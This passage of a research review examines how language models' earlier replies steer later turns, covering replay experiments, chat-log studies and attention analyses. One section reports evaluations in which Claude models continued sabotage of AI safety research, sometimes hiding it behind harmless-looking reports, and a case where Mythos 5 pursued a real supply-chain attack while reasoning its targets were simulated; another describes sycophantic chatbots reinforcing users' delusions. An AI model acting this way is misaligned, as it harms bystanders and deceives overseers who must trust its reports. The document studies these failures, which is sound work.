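Sinha and colleagues invented the replies in their histories, whereas Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, started from conversations that the models had produced. They gave Laban and colleagues' split instructions to five models: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-14B. On a scale from 0 to 1, all five scored lower than with the complete instruction, by between 0.137 (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 0.224 (Qwen3-14B).

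In the second of the two tests that could separate misread intentions from reliance on earlier guesses, Li and colleagues kept the user's messages unchanged, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the same model write the last reply again. Across 2,973 conversations, the average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577. This increase of 0.027 (95% confidence interval 0.013 to 0.041) is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about a seventh of the average loss. The models should have recovered far more if reliance on earlier replies were the whole explanation.

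The edit can also do harm, because the user's messages were responses to the original replies. If the model had asked whether the list should be in alphabetical order and the user had answered "Yes", the edited conversation contains the "Yes" without the question. The average combines this harm with the benefit. Li and colleagues also point out that other researchers have reduced the loss by changing the training, which weakens Liu and colleagues' argument that better training alone can't solve the problem.

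Replacing long replies with one word makes the context much shorter, which might help by itself. To test this, Li and colleagues used a subset of 264 conversations to compare a single "Acknowledged" with enough repetitions of the word to match the length of each original reply. The short version raised the score by 0.069 and the long version by 0.068, so the content of the replies mattered apart from their length. However, a page of one repeated word is unusual in a conversation, so the long version isn't a perfectly neutral replacement. Both increases are larger than the 0.027 for all the conversations, but the subset was small and its confidence intervals include that value.

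The effect varied greatly between models and tasks:

- **Commands for other software** improved the most, by 0.223. In Laban and colleagues' example of this task, the user asks for a 35-minute playlist, then names Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, and only later divides the time into 20 and 15 minutes. Any command the model writes before the last message is likely to be wrong.
- **Python functions** got worse by 0.133. An early draft of a program may contain a good deal of correct work, which the edit throws away.
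- **DeepSeek V3.2** got worse by 0.149 across the tasks, while the average for each of the other four models improved. The overall figures imply an average improvement of about 0.07 for those four. Why DeepSeek should differ is unclear.

Among the 1,924 conversations in which the final answer was either right or wrong, the edit corrected 303 of 595 wrong answers (50.9%) and made 195 of 1,329 right answers wrong (14.7%). The number of right answers rose from 1,329 to 1,437, or from 69% to 75% of the conversations.

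The percentages for rescued and spoiled answers may partly reflect chance, because a model can get a different result when it reruns an unchanged conversation. Even at a temperature of zero, the models' results were not fully repeatable. Li and colleagues ran each of 60 edits with large effects three times, and only 43 had the same kind of effect every time. Some of the rescued failures would probably have become successes without any edit, and some of the spoiled successes would have failed. One could find out how many by rerunning the unedited conversations. Chance is less of a concern for the overall rise in the score, since gains and losses from repetition alone should roughly cancel out.

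### Changing one reply at a time

Replacing all the earlier replies at once can't show which of them made the model do worse, so Li and colleagues tested them one at a time in a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They replaced one reply with "Acknowledged", kept everything before it, and had the model regenerate all the later replies to the recorded user messages. They did this separately for each reply before the last in 237 conversations, chosen from those in which the model did clearly worse than with the complete instruction.

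In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one of these edits improved the result. In 100 of those 151, more than one edit helped, so there was often no single reply where the conversation went wrong. When every conversation is given equal weight, 31.5% of the edits helped, 57.6% made no difference and 10.8% made the result worse. A reply's distance from the end of the conversation barely predicted whether replacing it would help.

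The figure of 63.7% covers only conversations that had already gone badly. Repeated tries also raise the figure. Li and colleagues tested about six edits per conversation, and an answer that was simply wrong could improve but couldn't get worse. If each new attempt had a 15% chance of success for reasons unrelated to the edit (an invented figure), and the attempts were independent, six attempts would produce at least one success 62% of the time. The real rate of chance improvements may be much lower, but without knowing it, nobody can tell how many of the conversations failed because of a particular reply.

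Li and colleagues also looked for traces of these effects in the activations of Qwen3-14B. They compared each edited conversation with the original at the end of every later user message, where only the earlier history differs. Edits that improved the result changed these activations slightly more than edits that made no difference. This held when they compared edits within the same conversation, and when they weighted the three tasks they examined equally. Pooling all the edits gave the opposite result, because the two groups contained different mixtures of tasks. The finding reveals little about the mechanism, because at a temperature of zero a model can hardly give a different answer unless its activations differ somewhere.

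In a more direct test, the researchers copied activations from the original conversation into the edited one at the last user message. If this removed the improvement, those activations would be part of its cause. For descriptions of tables, the effect at each layer was broadly similar in two separate sets of conversations. But in the second set, the effect in the layers they had chosen beforehand was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

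Li and colleagues' other measurements also differed between tasks. The amount of attention a reply received did not indicate whether replacing it would help. Shifts in attention among earlier replies were associated with improvement only for software commands, and when each task was analyzed separately, the change in activations was clear only for code. They found no single internal sign of a harmful reply, so a developer couldn't use any one of these measurements to decide which replies to delete.

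### Air traffic control and speech

Earlier replies can do harm even when they aren't false. In *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, Ghazanfari, Casanova and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the controller's part in a real flight over San Francisco Bay. The pilot's 36 messages came from a transcript. In one condition the model saw its own earlier replies, and in the other it saw the human controller's. The researchers scored each new reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the controller's wording it shared in the same order.

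With the most detailed of five sets of instructions, replacing the models' own histories with the true history raised the scores of all nine models, by an average of 0.057. Their own histories had led them into a loop. In one example, the model answered "Roger" three times in a row and did not pass the pilot on to another control tower when it should have. With the true history, it gave the correct tower and radio frequency. The repeated "Roger" was a pattern that the model continued, much like the missing working in Sinha and colleagues' experiment.

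With the simplest instructions, the true history did not change this score, and the average gain over all five sets was too small to be statistically significant. The paper's conclusion that the true history restored performance in all the models therefore holds only for the most detailed instructions. The true history also contained weather readings and other figures, and models that saw them were more likely to invent figures. A correct history can lead to a new mistake if the model copies the form of the earlier replies without having the facts they were based on.

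A speech model's earlier judgement can mislead it even when the audio contains the evidence it needs. *Do SpeechLMs Hear Their Own Opinions?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied systems that track a speaker's emotion by processing one stretch of audio at a time, with the previous label in the prompt. The researchers gave 120 short clips to Qwen2-Audio, a model that takes sound as input, and tested the same clips with each of six emotions as the previous label. Accuracy was 72.5% without a previous label and 30.4% with one.

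This drop exaggerates the problem in practice, because the experiment deliberately made five of every six labels wrong. The rate at which the model adopted a wrong label when given one is more informative. It was 71% overall, and ranged from under 5% for one emotion to 98% for another. The rate never fell below 59.7% across ten different prompts, seven of which told the model to ignore the previous label. Yet a correct previous label raised accuracy by 17 to 41 percentage points on clips that were hard to judge from the sound alone. A system that discarded earlier labels would lose useful evidence, because a speaker's mood often lasts from one moment to the next.

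### Users who cannot react

All the replay experiments use recorded user messages. If a model had answered a request for a database query with "Acknowledged", a real user would have asked where the query was. If it had asked a question instead of guessing, the user would probably have answered it. Replay leaves out these reactions, which are part of how an earlier reply affects the outcome.

As before, u₁ and u₂ are the user's messages and a₁ is the model's reply between them. If y is the final score, the average score after a particular reply in a live conversation is

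average(y | u₁, a₁) = Σ p(u₂ | u₁, a₁) · average(y | u₁, a₁, u₂)

where the sum runs over all the messages the user might send next. Changing a₁ affects both factors. It changes what the user is likely to say, and it changes what the model does with whatever the user says. Replay fixes u₂ at the recorded message and measures only the second effect. This is an advantage for studying the model, because any difference in the result must come from the model's side. But it can't show how much better a conversation would have gone if the model had replied differently.

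Leaving out users' reactions could make earlier replies look more or less influential than they are. A user who notices a wrong guess and objects can keep it from affecting later replies. Laban and colleagues' simulated user seldom did this, and Liu and colleagues blame such passive behaviour for much of the fall in performance. Users can also make things worse by giving up, misunderstanding the reply or accepting a wrong answer and building on it. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go wrong more often than their simulated ones, because their simulated user stayed on topic and always supplied every requirement by the end. Ghazanfari and colleagues likewise think their fixed transcript understates the harm from early errors, since a real pilot would have had to ask for clarification.

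Researchers have also removed the model's replies from logs of real chats. People wrote the messages in these logs for their own purposes, but those messages can't change in response to the edit. Only a live experiment, in which people continue from different versions of the same reply, could measure how an edit affects both the model's later replies and the user's later messages.

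## Observations of real conversations and developers' tests

In real chats, people change the subject, ask unrelated questions and correct the model, so its earlier replies may matter less than in a conversation about a single task. Huang, Choshen and colleagues tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026), using 350 conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, two public collections of chat logs. Each conversation had five to ten exchanges, on subjects such as coding, mathematics, business and creative writing. Four models wrote new replies to the recorded user messages: Qwen3-4B, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.2 and a small version of DeepSeek-R1.

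### Real chats with a shortened history

From the second message onwards, each model answered with the full history and with four shorter versions of it. The first version replaced each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary that the model under test wrote itself. The second kept only the last exchange. The third kept all the user's messages but replaced every reply with "[Response provided]", and the fourth contained only the current message.

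GPT-5 compared each result with the same model's reply to the full history, and chose a winner or declared a tie. It judged quality and staying on topic separately. The table shows how many of the four models did at least about as well with the shorter history as with the full one.

| What the model saw | Quality | Staying on topic |
|---|---|---|
| User's messages and one-sentence summaries | 3 | 4 |
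| Last exchange only | 3 | 4 |
| User's messages only | 1 | 2 |
| Current message only | 0 | 0 |

"About as well" is a lenient standard. It includes cases in which the full history clearly won, as long as the confidence intervals for the two win rates were within 10 percentage points of each other.

Summaries often did better than the full text. Together with the last-exchange version, they matched the full text in most comparisons while using about an eighth of the context. The earlier abstract of *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* covers only three shortened histories and gives a reduction of up to tenfold. Summaries also made the new replies about 25% shorter. In one chat about a method for training neural networks, the reply with the full history mostly answered the user's previous question again, whereas the reply with summaries addressed the new one. Removing the replies caused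 a modest loss of quality, so the models needed some record of what they had said.

One reason for these results is that many messages didn't depend on the history. GPT-5 classified 36.4% of later user messages as self-contained, such as "How do you call a function inside a function in Python?" Another 30.5% gave concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% referred back without saying what to change, as in "Reflect on your response". Huang and colleagues found that, for Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2, removing the earlier replies made little difference when the message was self-contained and did the most harm when it was a follow-up. Even among follow-ups, the version without replies won about 40% of comparisons for Qwen3-4B and 30% for GPT-5.2.

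The overall averages are therefore weak evidence of how much models rely on their earlier replies. If a user asks about Python halfway through a chat about films, the two versions will probably tie whether or not the model tends to defend its mistakes.

The main experiment also used earlier replies from the logs, written by GPT-4 and other leading models of the time, rather than the tested models' own. When Huang and colleagues instead let each model's own replies accumulate, removing them improved the results for GPT-OSS-20B and the small DeepSeek model. Qwen3-4B and GPT-5.2 still produced better replies with the full history. Poor replies may do more harm than good ones, but this can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-4B, the smallest of the four models, benefited from keeping its own replies.

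All these comparisons rely on GPT-5's judgement. One of the researchers checked 80 of its decisions and agreed with 74 of them on quality. But GPT-5 judged with the full history in view, so the earlier replies could have influenced it too. When it saw only the user's messages, answers written without the earlier replies often did about as well as answers written with the full history. Huang and colleagues also tested 103 of Laban and colleagues' split mathematics problems, which can be scored without a judge. Removing the replies recovered part of the lost accuracy, which is consistent with Li and colleagues' result from replacing replies with "Acknowledged".

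Huang and colleagues also trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether to show GPT-5.2 its earlier replies. With the classifier, GPT-5.2 kept over 99% of its full-history performance while using 87% as many tokens. But the classifier predicted GPT-5's preferences only weakly, scoring 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and no single feature of the conversation was a statistically significant predictor. Like Li and colleagues, they found no reliable way to tell when an earlier reply would do harm.

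### Errors that pass from one reply to the next

In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, a user asked GPT-5.2 for a function that would plot some data with UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as points on a flat plot. The model's code set the distance measure to "jaccard", which compares lists of yes-or-no values. When the user later wrote "Use TSNE instead", naming another such method, the model kept that setting in the t-SNE version. When its earlier replies were left out of the conversation, it wrote t-SNE code without the setting.

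The setting very probably came from the UMAP code, since it was absent when the model wasn't given that code. It is less clear whether keeping it was a mistake. Huang and colleagues say the software's t-SNE solver can't use this distance measure, in which case the new function would fail. If the solver does accept it, keeping it could be sensible, because the measure suits yes-or-no data whatever the plotting method. The user asked for a different method and didn't mention distances.

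Another example has a clearer mistake. A Qwen3 model wrote a paper on novels with child narrators and included *The Bell Jar* and *The Handmaid's Tale*, which both have adult narrators. The user then supplied an essay that neither mentioned nor suggested either book and asked for an abstract. The model listed both books among the essay's key texts. It didn't list them when its earlier replies were missing.

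To estimate how often this happens, Huang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 729 of GPT-5.2's answers for harm from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of them (14.3%), and 59 of the 150 conversations contained at least one flagged answer. In 39 of these answers, the largest group, GPT-5.2 kept to the task or assumptions of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else. Another 30 involved code and 27 involved false facts. The researchers checked only some of the flagged answers by hand, and as the t-SNE example shows, it can be hard to tell a harmful carry-over from a reasonable one.

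Huang and colleagues then tested whether the length of the history was responsible. For the 96 cases in the three largest groups, they replaced the earlier replies with unrelated Wikipedia passages or code of the same length, and had GPT-5.2 answer again. Haiku flagged none of the new answers. They conclude that the content of the replies matters more than their length.

The conclusion is plausible, but the test was almost bound to support it. A model can't repeat a false claim from its earlier reply if a Wikipedia passage has replaced that reply. Haiku checked only for errors that came from earlier replies and wouldn't have counted new mistakes by GPT-5.2, so the result doesn't show how many of the 96 answers became correct. In one case, GPT-5.2 apologised for the unrelated text in its "earlier replies", as though it had written the Wikipedia passages.

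### Reports from deployed systems

Companies have described similar problems in their products, usually without changing the conversation history to find the cause. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the model playing an early Pokémon game, working from written goals and a summary of its progress in its context. Gemini became fixated on tea, an item that the player must bring to a thirsty guard in later remakes but that doesn't exist in the version it was playing.

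Google uses the term "context poisoning" for when false information about a Pokémon game spreads through the goals and summary of the model playing it. These errors could take a very long time to undo. They led the model to keep repeating a false statement against common sense, and sometimes to adopt strange strategies, such as deliberately letting all its Pokémon faint.

The false belief about the tea originated outside the notes, probably in training data about the remakes. For a second run, the model was instructed to play as a newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game. The notes may have sustained such beliefs, but the model could also have kept recalling the tea from its training. Deleting the false notes and checking whether the belief returned would distinguish between these explanations.

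An older case is Bing's chatbot, which Microsoft launched in February 2023. After the first week, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or in the wrong tone. One explanation it gave was that very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering. According to TechFinitive's *Microsoft responds to Bing AI chat search engine ‘confusion’*, the company then limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day.

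The strange replies followed long sessions, but Microsoft's statement doesn't establish what about those sessions caused them. The cause could have been the length, the chatbot's own earlier replies, or the users, since people who ask more than 15 questions may be more likely to be testing a chatbot's limits. The turn limit would help in all three cases, so its success wouldn't show which explanation was right.

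OpenAI described a more serious problem in August 2025, after the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation gets longer (*Helping people when they need it most*, 2025, quoted in the press article *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). ChatGPT might correctly refer someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicide, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

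This statement attributes the failure to long conversations, but it doesn't separate the effect of the model's own replies from that of the user's messages or the length of the context. Removing the history would also remove useful evidence, because a person's state of mind may become clear only over many messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later updates meant to help the model notice risks that emerge gradually.

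A user and a chatbot sometimes build a false belief together. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe, and he cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project has documented almost 300 cases in which long interactions with chatbots led people to become very confident in outlandish beliefs.

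*Sycophantic Chatbots* uses a mathematical model to study how this could happen. The model simulates a conversation between a chatbot that tends to agree and an ideally rational user, who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. Even if the chatbot states only true facts, it can make such a user confident in something false by choosing facts that support what the user already suspects.

Suppose ten facts bear on a suspicion, three for it and seven against, and each supporting fact doubles the odds while each opposing fact halves them (the numbers are invented). A user who starts at even odds and hears all ten ends with odds of 16 to 1 against the suspicion. If the same user hears only the three supporting facts and takes them for a fair sample, the odds end at 8 to 1 in favour.

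In such a loop, the user's messages alone can carry the belief from one turn to the next. The user becomes more confident after each reply and says so in the next message, which the chatbot then agrees with. A model that ignored all its earlier replies could therefore still help build the belief, and replay experiments leave out this route.

The simulation shows that agreement can cause a spiral in principle, but it can't show what happened in the documented cases. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines records of actual conversations. Logs can show whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first, but they can't establish that the chatbot's replies caused the user's belief, because the user might have reached the same belief if the chatbot had replied differently.

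### Transcripts in which misconduct has already begun

If a model treats earlier turns as given, it might also continue harmful actions already in its history. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested this by placing Claude models in 297 scenarios as research agents inside an AI company. In the continuation test, described in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, a separate model first produced reasoning and actions intended to sabotage a piece of safety research. The testers cut this record off at various points and gave it to the model under test as the history of its task.

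Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3%, and Opus 4.7 in none. When the history contained no sabotage, none of the four began any. The sabotage in the history therefore probably caused the later sabotage, at least in these scenarios. In some of the remaining cases, the model may have stopped the sabotage without telling anyone about it, instead of correcting it.

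The testers also compared the models' reasoning with their statements to users in cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued it. In 65% of these cases, Mythos Preview reasoned about sabotage but presented its work as harmless, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why the models differ so much.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview reports similar results, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*: the model continued to compromise safety research more often than earlier models did, and its written reasoning became less faithful as it did so. UK AISI ran its tests with Anthropic, so the two documents may describe the same experiment.

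These percentages may not reflect ordinary use. All the models could reliably tell the scenarios from real use when the testers asked them to, and a model may behave better than usual if it detects a possible test. It may also behave differently if it detects that it didn't write the history.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) started from a real case of misconduct. In July 2026, during one of UK AISI's tests of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people rely on. The targets were real people who had nothing to do with the test, but the model wrote that they were simulated.

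To find out what would have stopped the model, the researchers summarized its transcript up to just before an important step in the attack. They then added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the target was a real person outside the test, and let the model resume for up to 50 turns. A simulator supplied the results of its actions, so nothing reached the internet.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16 additions. In separate runs, the researchers gave it the same summaries but asked about the target instead of letting it resume the task. With about four additions, it answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

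The mismatch between the model's answer and its actions resembles hallucination snowballing, in which GPT-4 could identify its own false claims in a new session. But Mythos 5 still had the record of the attack in its context when it correctly identified the attack as wrong, and it continued anyway when it resumed the task.

Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the target was simulated. For example, it often concluded that the owner of the target's software project must be an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found favored the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. The model also became more likely to reach this conclusion as the task went on, although the evidence didn't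 support it.

Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that it comes from training that favours completing tasks, though they acknowledge that their evidence for this cause is indirect. The model may also grow more confident because it takes each earlier step of the attack as a sign that the attack is allowed.

All these runs began with the attack under way, so they can't show whether Mythos 5 would have started it from a clean history. The researchers' other experiment, which bears on this question, used 100 simulated security challenges, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts at the assigned task. The first column of figures in the table gives the share of runs in which a model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider. The last column describes what the models did when they resumed from the edited summary of the July incident.

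| Model | Attack in a new challenge | Resuming from the July incident |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Always continued, unless told not to attack |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Left out of the results |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Frequently continued |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Frequently continued |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Frequently continued |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Frequently continued |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Frequently continued |
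| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Never continued |

(The researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of the second experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. It also usually stated that the results of its actions were fabricated in the new challenges, so its 32% is hard to interpret.)

Mythos 5 didn't need a history of misconduct to begin an attack. By contrast, Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never carried out an attack in a new challenge but frequently continued the one from July. An attack in progress may therefore have a large effect on models that would rarely start one.

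Other differences between the two experiments could explain the contrast. By the time of the summary, Mythos 5 had overcome many of the practical obstacles to the July attack. In the new challenges, GPT-5.5 gave such obstacles as its main reason for not attacking. The newer Claude models also often suspected that the new challenges were tests of their behaviour, which may have kept their rates low.

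The July summary described work by Mythos 5, so the other models were continuing an attack that a different model had begun. UK AISI points out that this could also happen outside a test, when several models work in the same research environment and one takes over another's task.

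## Measurements inside the network: how earlier text steers later text

Editing a transcript can show that an earlier reply changes what a model does later, but not how this happens inside the network. To study how, researchers measure activations and attention while the model processes a conversation. Measurements alone can't establish cause, because a pattern may appear when the model repeats earlier text without causing the repetition. To test whether the pattern is a cause, researchers have to alter it and see whether the output changes.

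### Attention and copying

Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. At every position, a head computes a score for that position and each earlier one, then converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. It combines information from these positions in proportion to their weights. If the word "Sydney" has a weight of 0.7, most of what the head passes on comes from that word's position. A large weight shows where the head's information comes from, but later layers may make little use of that information.

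Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied heads that continue a sequence the text has already contained. Suppose the name "Mira Voss" appears early in a conversation, each word is one token, and the latest token is a second "Mira". *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* divides the process into three steps:

1. At "Voss", a head in an earlier layer brings in information about the token before it, so the activations there record that "Mira" came first.
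2. At the second "Mira", the induction head gives a high weight to any position that follows an earlier "Mira". In this case that is "Voss".
3. The induction head raises the probability of the token at that position, so "Voss" becomes a likely continuation.

The name doesn't have to appear in the training data, because the process depends only on the order of tokens in the context. According to *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), matching and copying can also produce approximate repetition. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads play a major role in in-context learning generally. They had causal evidence for this in small networks, but their evidence for large ones was mostly correlational.

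Induction heads emerge during training without anyone designing them. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) and found that the time before an induction head emerges grows with the square of the context length.

*Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) reports that the more often a whole sentence has appeared in the context, the more likely a model is to write it again. The effect was stronger for sentences that were probable to begin with, and their probability leveled off at a high value after a few repetitions. A model that always chooses the most likely token can then get stuck repeating the same sentence. Induction heads are a natural explanation, because each repetition adds another occurrence to copy from, but the rising probability alone doesn't show which heads are responsible.

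According to Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), a model's tendency to finish a sentence can also delay its change of course.

Copying can explain why a model repeats a phrase or format, such as the air traffic controller's "Roger", but not how it produces new arguments for an earlier mistake.

### Attention to the model's earlier replies

Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found a pattern of attention that might explain why an agent's actions may resemble one another even when the wording differs. For example, when an agent wrote the tenth token of a reply, it gave extra attention to tokens around the tenth position in its earlier replies. On a chart with the current reply along one axis and an earlier reply along the other, this attention forms a diagonal line.

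Wan and colleagues interpret the diagonal as a sign that the agent imitates its own history, treating it as a series of examples even though nobody has selected them for quality. They call the resulting tendency to repeat earlier behaviour conversational inertia. As the history grew, the agent's attention to its own replies rose steadily, while its attention to the user's messages, which described the results of its actions, stayed about the same.

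The diagonal could also have a harmless cause. If every reply states a reason and then an action, a model might attend to the corresponding parts of earlier replies just to keep the format. Attention also provides little evidence about harm, since Li and colleagues found no single internal sign of a harmful reply.

An experiment in a maze gives more direct evidence that agents follow their own history. Wan and colleagues started an agent from the same square with one of two invented histories. Its last four moves had either taken it straight there (left, left, up, up) or gone back and forth (right, left, right, left). The agent did much worse over the next 60 steps with the back-and-forth history, even when it could see only the latest six rounds. It had probably copied the invented moves before they dropped out of view, so its recent history still contained the same pattern.

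The researchers chose the histories, so the difference in results is causal evidence. But the two histories also revealed different squares of the maze, so imitation may not account for the whole difference.

One remedy is to clear the history from time to time. Wan and colleagues usually let the history grow to 12 rounds, then cut it back to the latest one. After the bad opening in the maze, the agent scored 32.8 with this method, compared with 3.1 when it always saw the latest six rounds.

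They also trained models to resist inertia. At the same point in a task, a model generated one action from a long history and another from the latest six rounds. Training then made the second action more likely relative to the first, with only the short history as input. This training required no information about which action was better. They discarded pairs in which the two actions were the same, collected 1,000 pairs from each of eight environments, and adjusted 0.4% of the model's parameters.

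The environments were a maze, household tasks, online shopping, crafting and four games. The table gives average scores out of 100.

| Model | Long history | Latest six rounds | History cleared periodically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 54.4 | 64.9 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-8B after preference training | 59.0 | 67.4 | 72.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.3 | 58.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B after preference training | 47.9 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
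| GPT-4o-mini | 64.6 | 66.0 | 71.1 |

The training raised Qwen's scores by 2.5 to 4.6 points but hardly changed Llama's. Both small models did much worse with a long history. The difference was slight for GPT-4o-mini, which did better with a long history than with six rounds in household tasks (62.0 against 52.5) and shopping (45.5 against 37.8). An agent searching cupboards loses track of which ones it has searched when its history is removed.

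Preference training also reduced diagonal attention by more than 10%, a larger drop than in attention to earlier replies as a whole. This fits the imitation account, but the training changed both the model's attention and its choice of actions, so the result can't show that one caused the other. Actions based on a long history also tended to be worse, so learning to avoid them could improve results for reasons unrelated to imitation. Wan and colleagues say they haven't established causation. A direct test would be to weaken only the diagonal attention while the agent is working and check whether its actions become more varied.

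### Refusals and mistakes from one turn to the next

A model that has just refused a request may be more likely to refuse the next one. In *Old Habits Die Hard*, Simhi, Barez and colleagues (2026) measured this carryover for refusals, wrong answers (which they call hallucinations) and sycophancy. They treated each conversation as a two-state Markov chain, in which a reply either shows the behaviour or doesn't, and the probability that the next reply shows it depends only on whether the current one does.

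The table shows the average probabilities for three small openly available models on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model might refuse.

| Previous reply | Next reply is a refusal | Next reply is not a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Not a refusal | 0.33 | 0.67 |

If the previous reply didn't help predict the next, the two rows would be the same, and the two probabilities of staying in the same state would add up to 1. They add up to 0.90 + 0.67 = 1.57. The excess of 0.57 equals the difference between 0.90 and 0.33, so a refusal raises the predicted probability of another refusal by 57 percentage points.

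In a Markov chain, the difference shrinks by the same factor at every turn, so it would be 0.57² (about 0.32) after two turns and 0.57³ (about 0.19) after three. The previous reply influenced the models most, but the two before it had some additional influence, so the models did not follow the chain exactly.

Simhi and colleagues built these conversations from existing questions, placing similar questions next to each other. They also shuffled the questions to see what happened when the topic kept changing. In another test, with Llama 3.1 8B, they compared replies to the same question after different previous replies. The next table gives the carryover in percentage points, calculated as in the example.

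| Behaviour | Similar questions together | Questions shuffled | Same question, Llama only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, Natural Questions | 13 | 0 | 3 |
| Wrong answers, TriviaQA | 12 | 1 | 3 |
| Refusals, SORRY-Bench | 57 | 9 | 17 |
| Refusals, Do-Not-Answer | 59 | 4 | 5 |
| Sycophancy, unsure user with a right answer | 33 | 12 | 20 |
| Sycophancy, confident user with a wrong answer | 14 | 6 | 13 |

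Simhi and colleagues conclude that history has less influence when the topic changes, but the order of the questions is a simpler explanation for much of the drop. Similar requests tend to be similarly dangerous, and similar trivia questions similarly hard, so when they are grouped together a model could produce runs of refusals or mistakes even if its earlier replies had no effect. Shuffling the questions breaks up these runs.

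The last column largely avoids this problem, and its figures for refusals and wrong answers are much smaller than those in the first. The comparison is rough because the first column averages three models. The last column also does not isolate the effect of the model's own reply. A refusal usually follows a dangerous request, and that request might make the model more cautious whether or not it had refused.

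In the shuffled trivia conversations, a wrong answer raised the chance of another by at most about one percentage point, far less than in the invented example with two authors. The three models therefore don't seem to have inferred a generally careless author from one ordinary mistake. Sinha and colleagues found a clear effect when they filled the context with wrong replies to a single repeated task, which is much stronger evidence of a pattern.

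Simhi and colleagues then looked in the activations for a counterpart to carryover. They averaged the activations at the first token of replies that showed a behaviour, did the same for replies that didn't, and measured the angle between the two averages. The angle was 34 to 67 degrees for refusals, depending on the model and question set, 15 to 28 degrees for sycophancy, and 6 to 14 degrees for wrong answers. Across the 18 combinations of model and question set, larger angles went with more carryover, with a rank correlation of 0.78 (1 would mean the two rankings matched exactly).

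Simhi and colleagues describe a large angle as a "geometric trap" that keeps the model in its current state. But when they shuffled the questions, most of the carryover disappeared while the angles stayed about the same, so a large angle isn't enough to keep a model in its current state. Refusals also tend to open with stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", so part of the angle may reflect a different first word. The researchers acknowledge that the correlation doesn't demonstrate causation.

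### A proposed mathematical cause of the blind spot

The 0.57 in the refusal example is an eigenvalue, a factor by which each step shrinks or enlarges a difference. Petrova and Vejsiu use the same kind of quantity to explain why models correct an error in a user's message more readily than the same error in their own reply. They treat an error as a small disturbance to the model's activations. If the matrix Jₜ describes how a small change at one step alters the activations at the next, the combined effect over T steps is

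F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁

The spectral radius, ρ, is the size of the largest eigenvalue of F. When F is applied repeatedly, every disturbance dies out if ρ is below 1, but some persist or grow if ρ is 1 or more. Petrova and Vejsiu's main theorem is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They reason that the error then distorts the model's predictions so much that the wrong continuation looks at least as good as the right one. Other theorems concern correction words such as "Wait", training with rewards, and models that generate images.

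Two of the assumptions don't fit a chat model. The proof treats a model's own error as a disturbance to its activations but a user's error as fixed tokens in the prompt. Both errors are tokens in the context, and Tsui supplied the same wrong answer in both places. The theory also assumes that the activations at each token develop directly from those at the previous token. In a transformer, they develop from layer to layer and draw on earlier tokens only through attention.

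The theorem about "Wait" has problems of its own. It states that a correction word works if its effect on the activations, κ, is greater than

κ* = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

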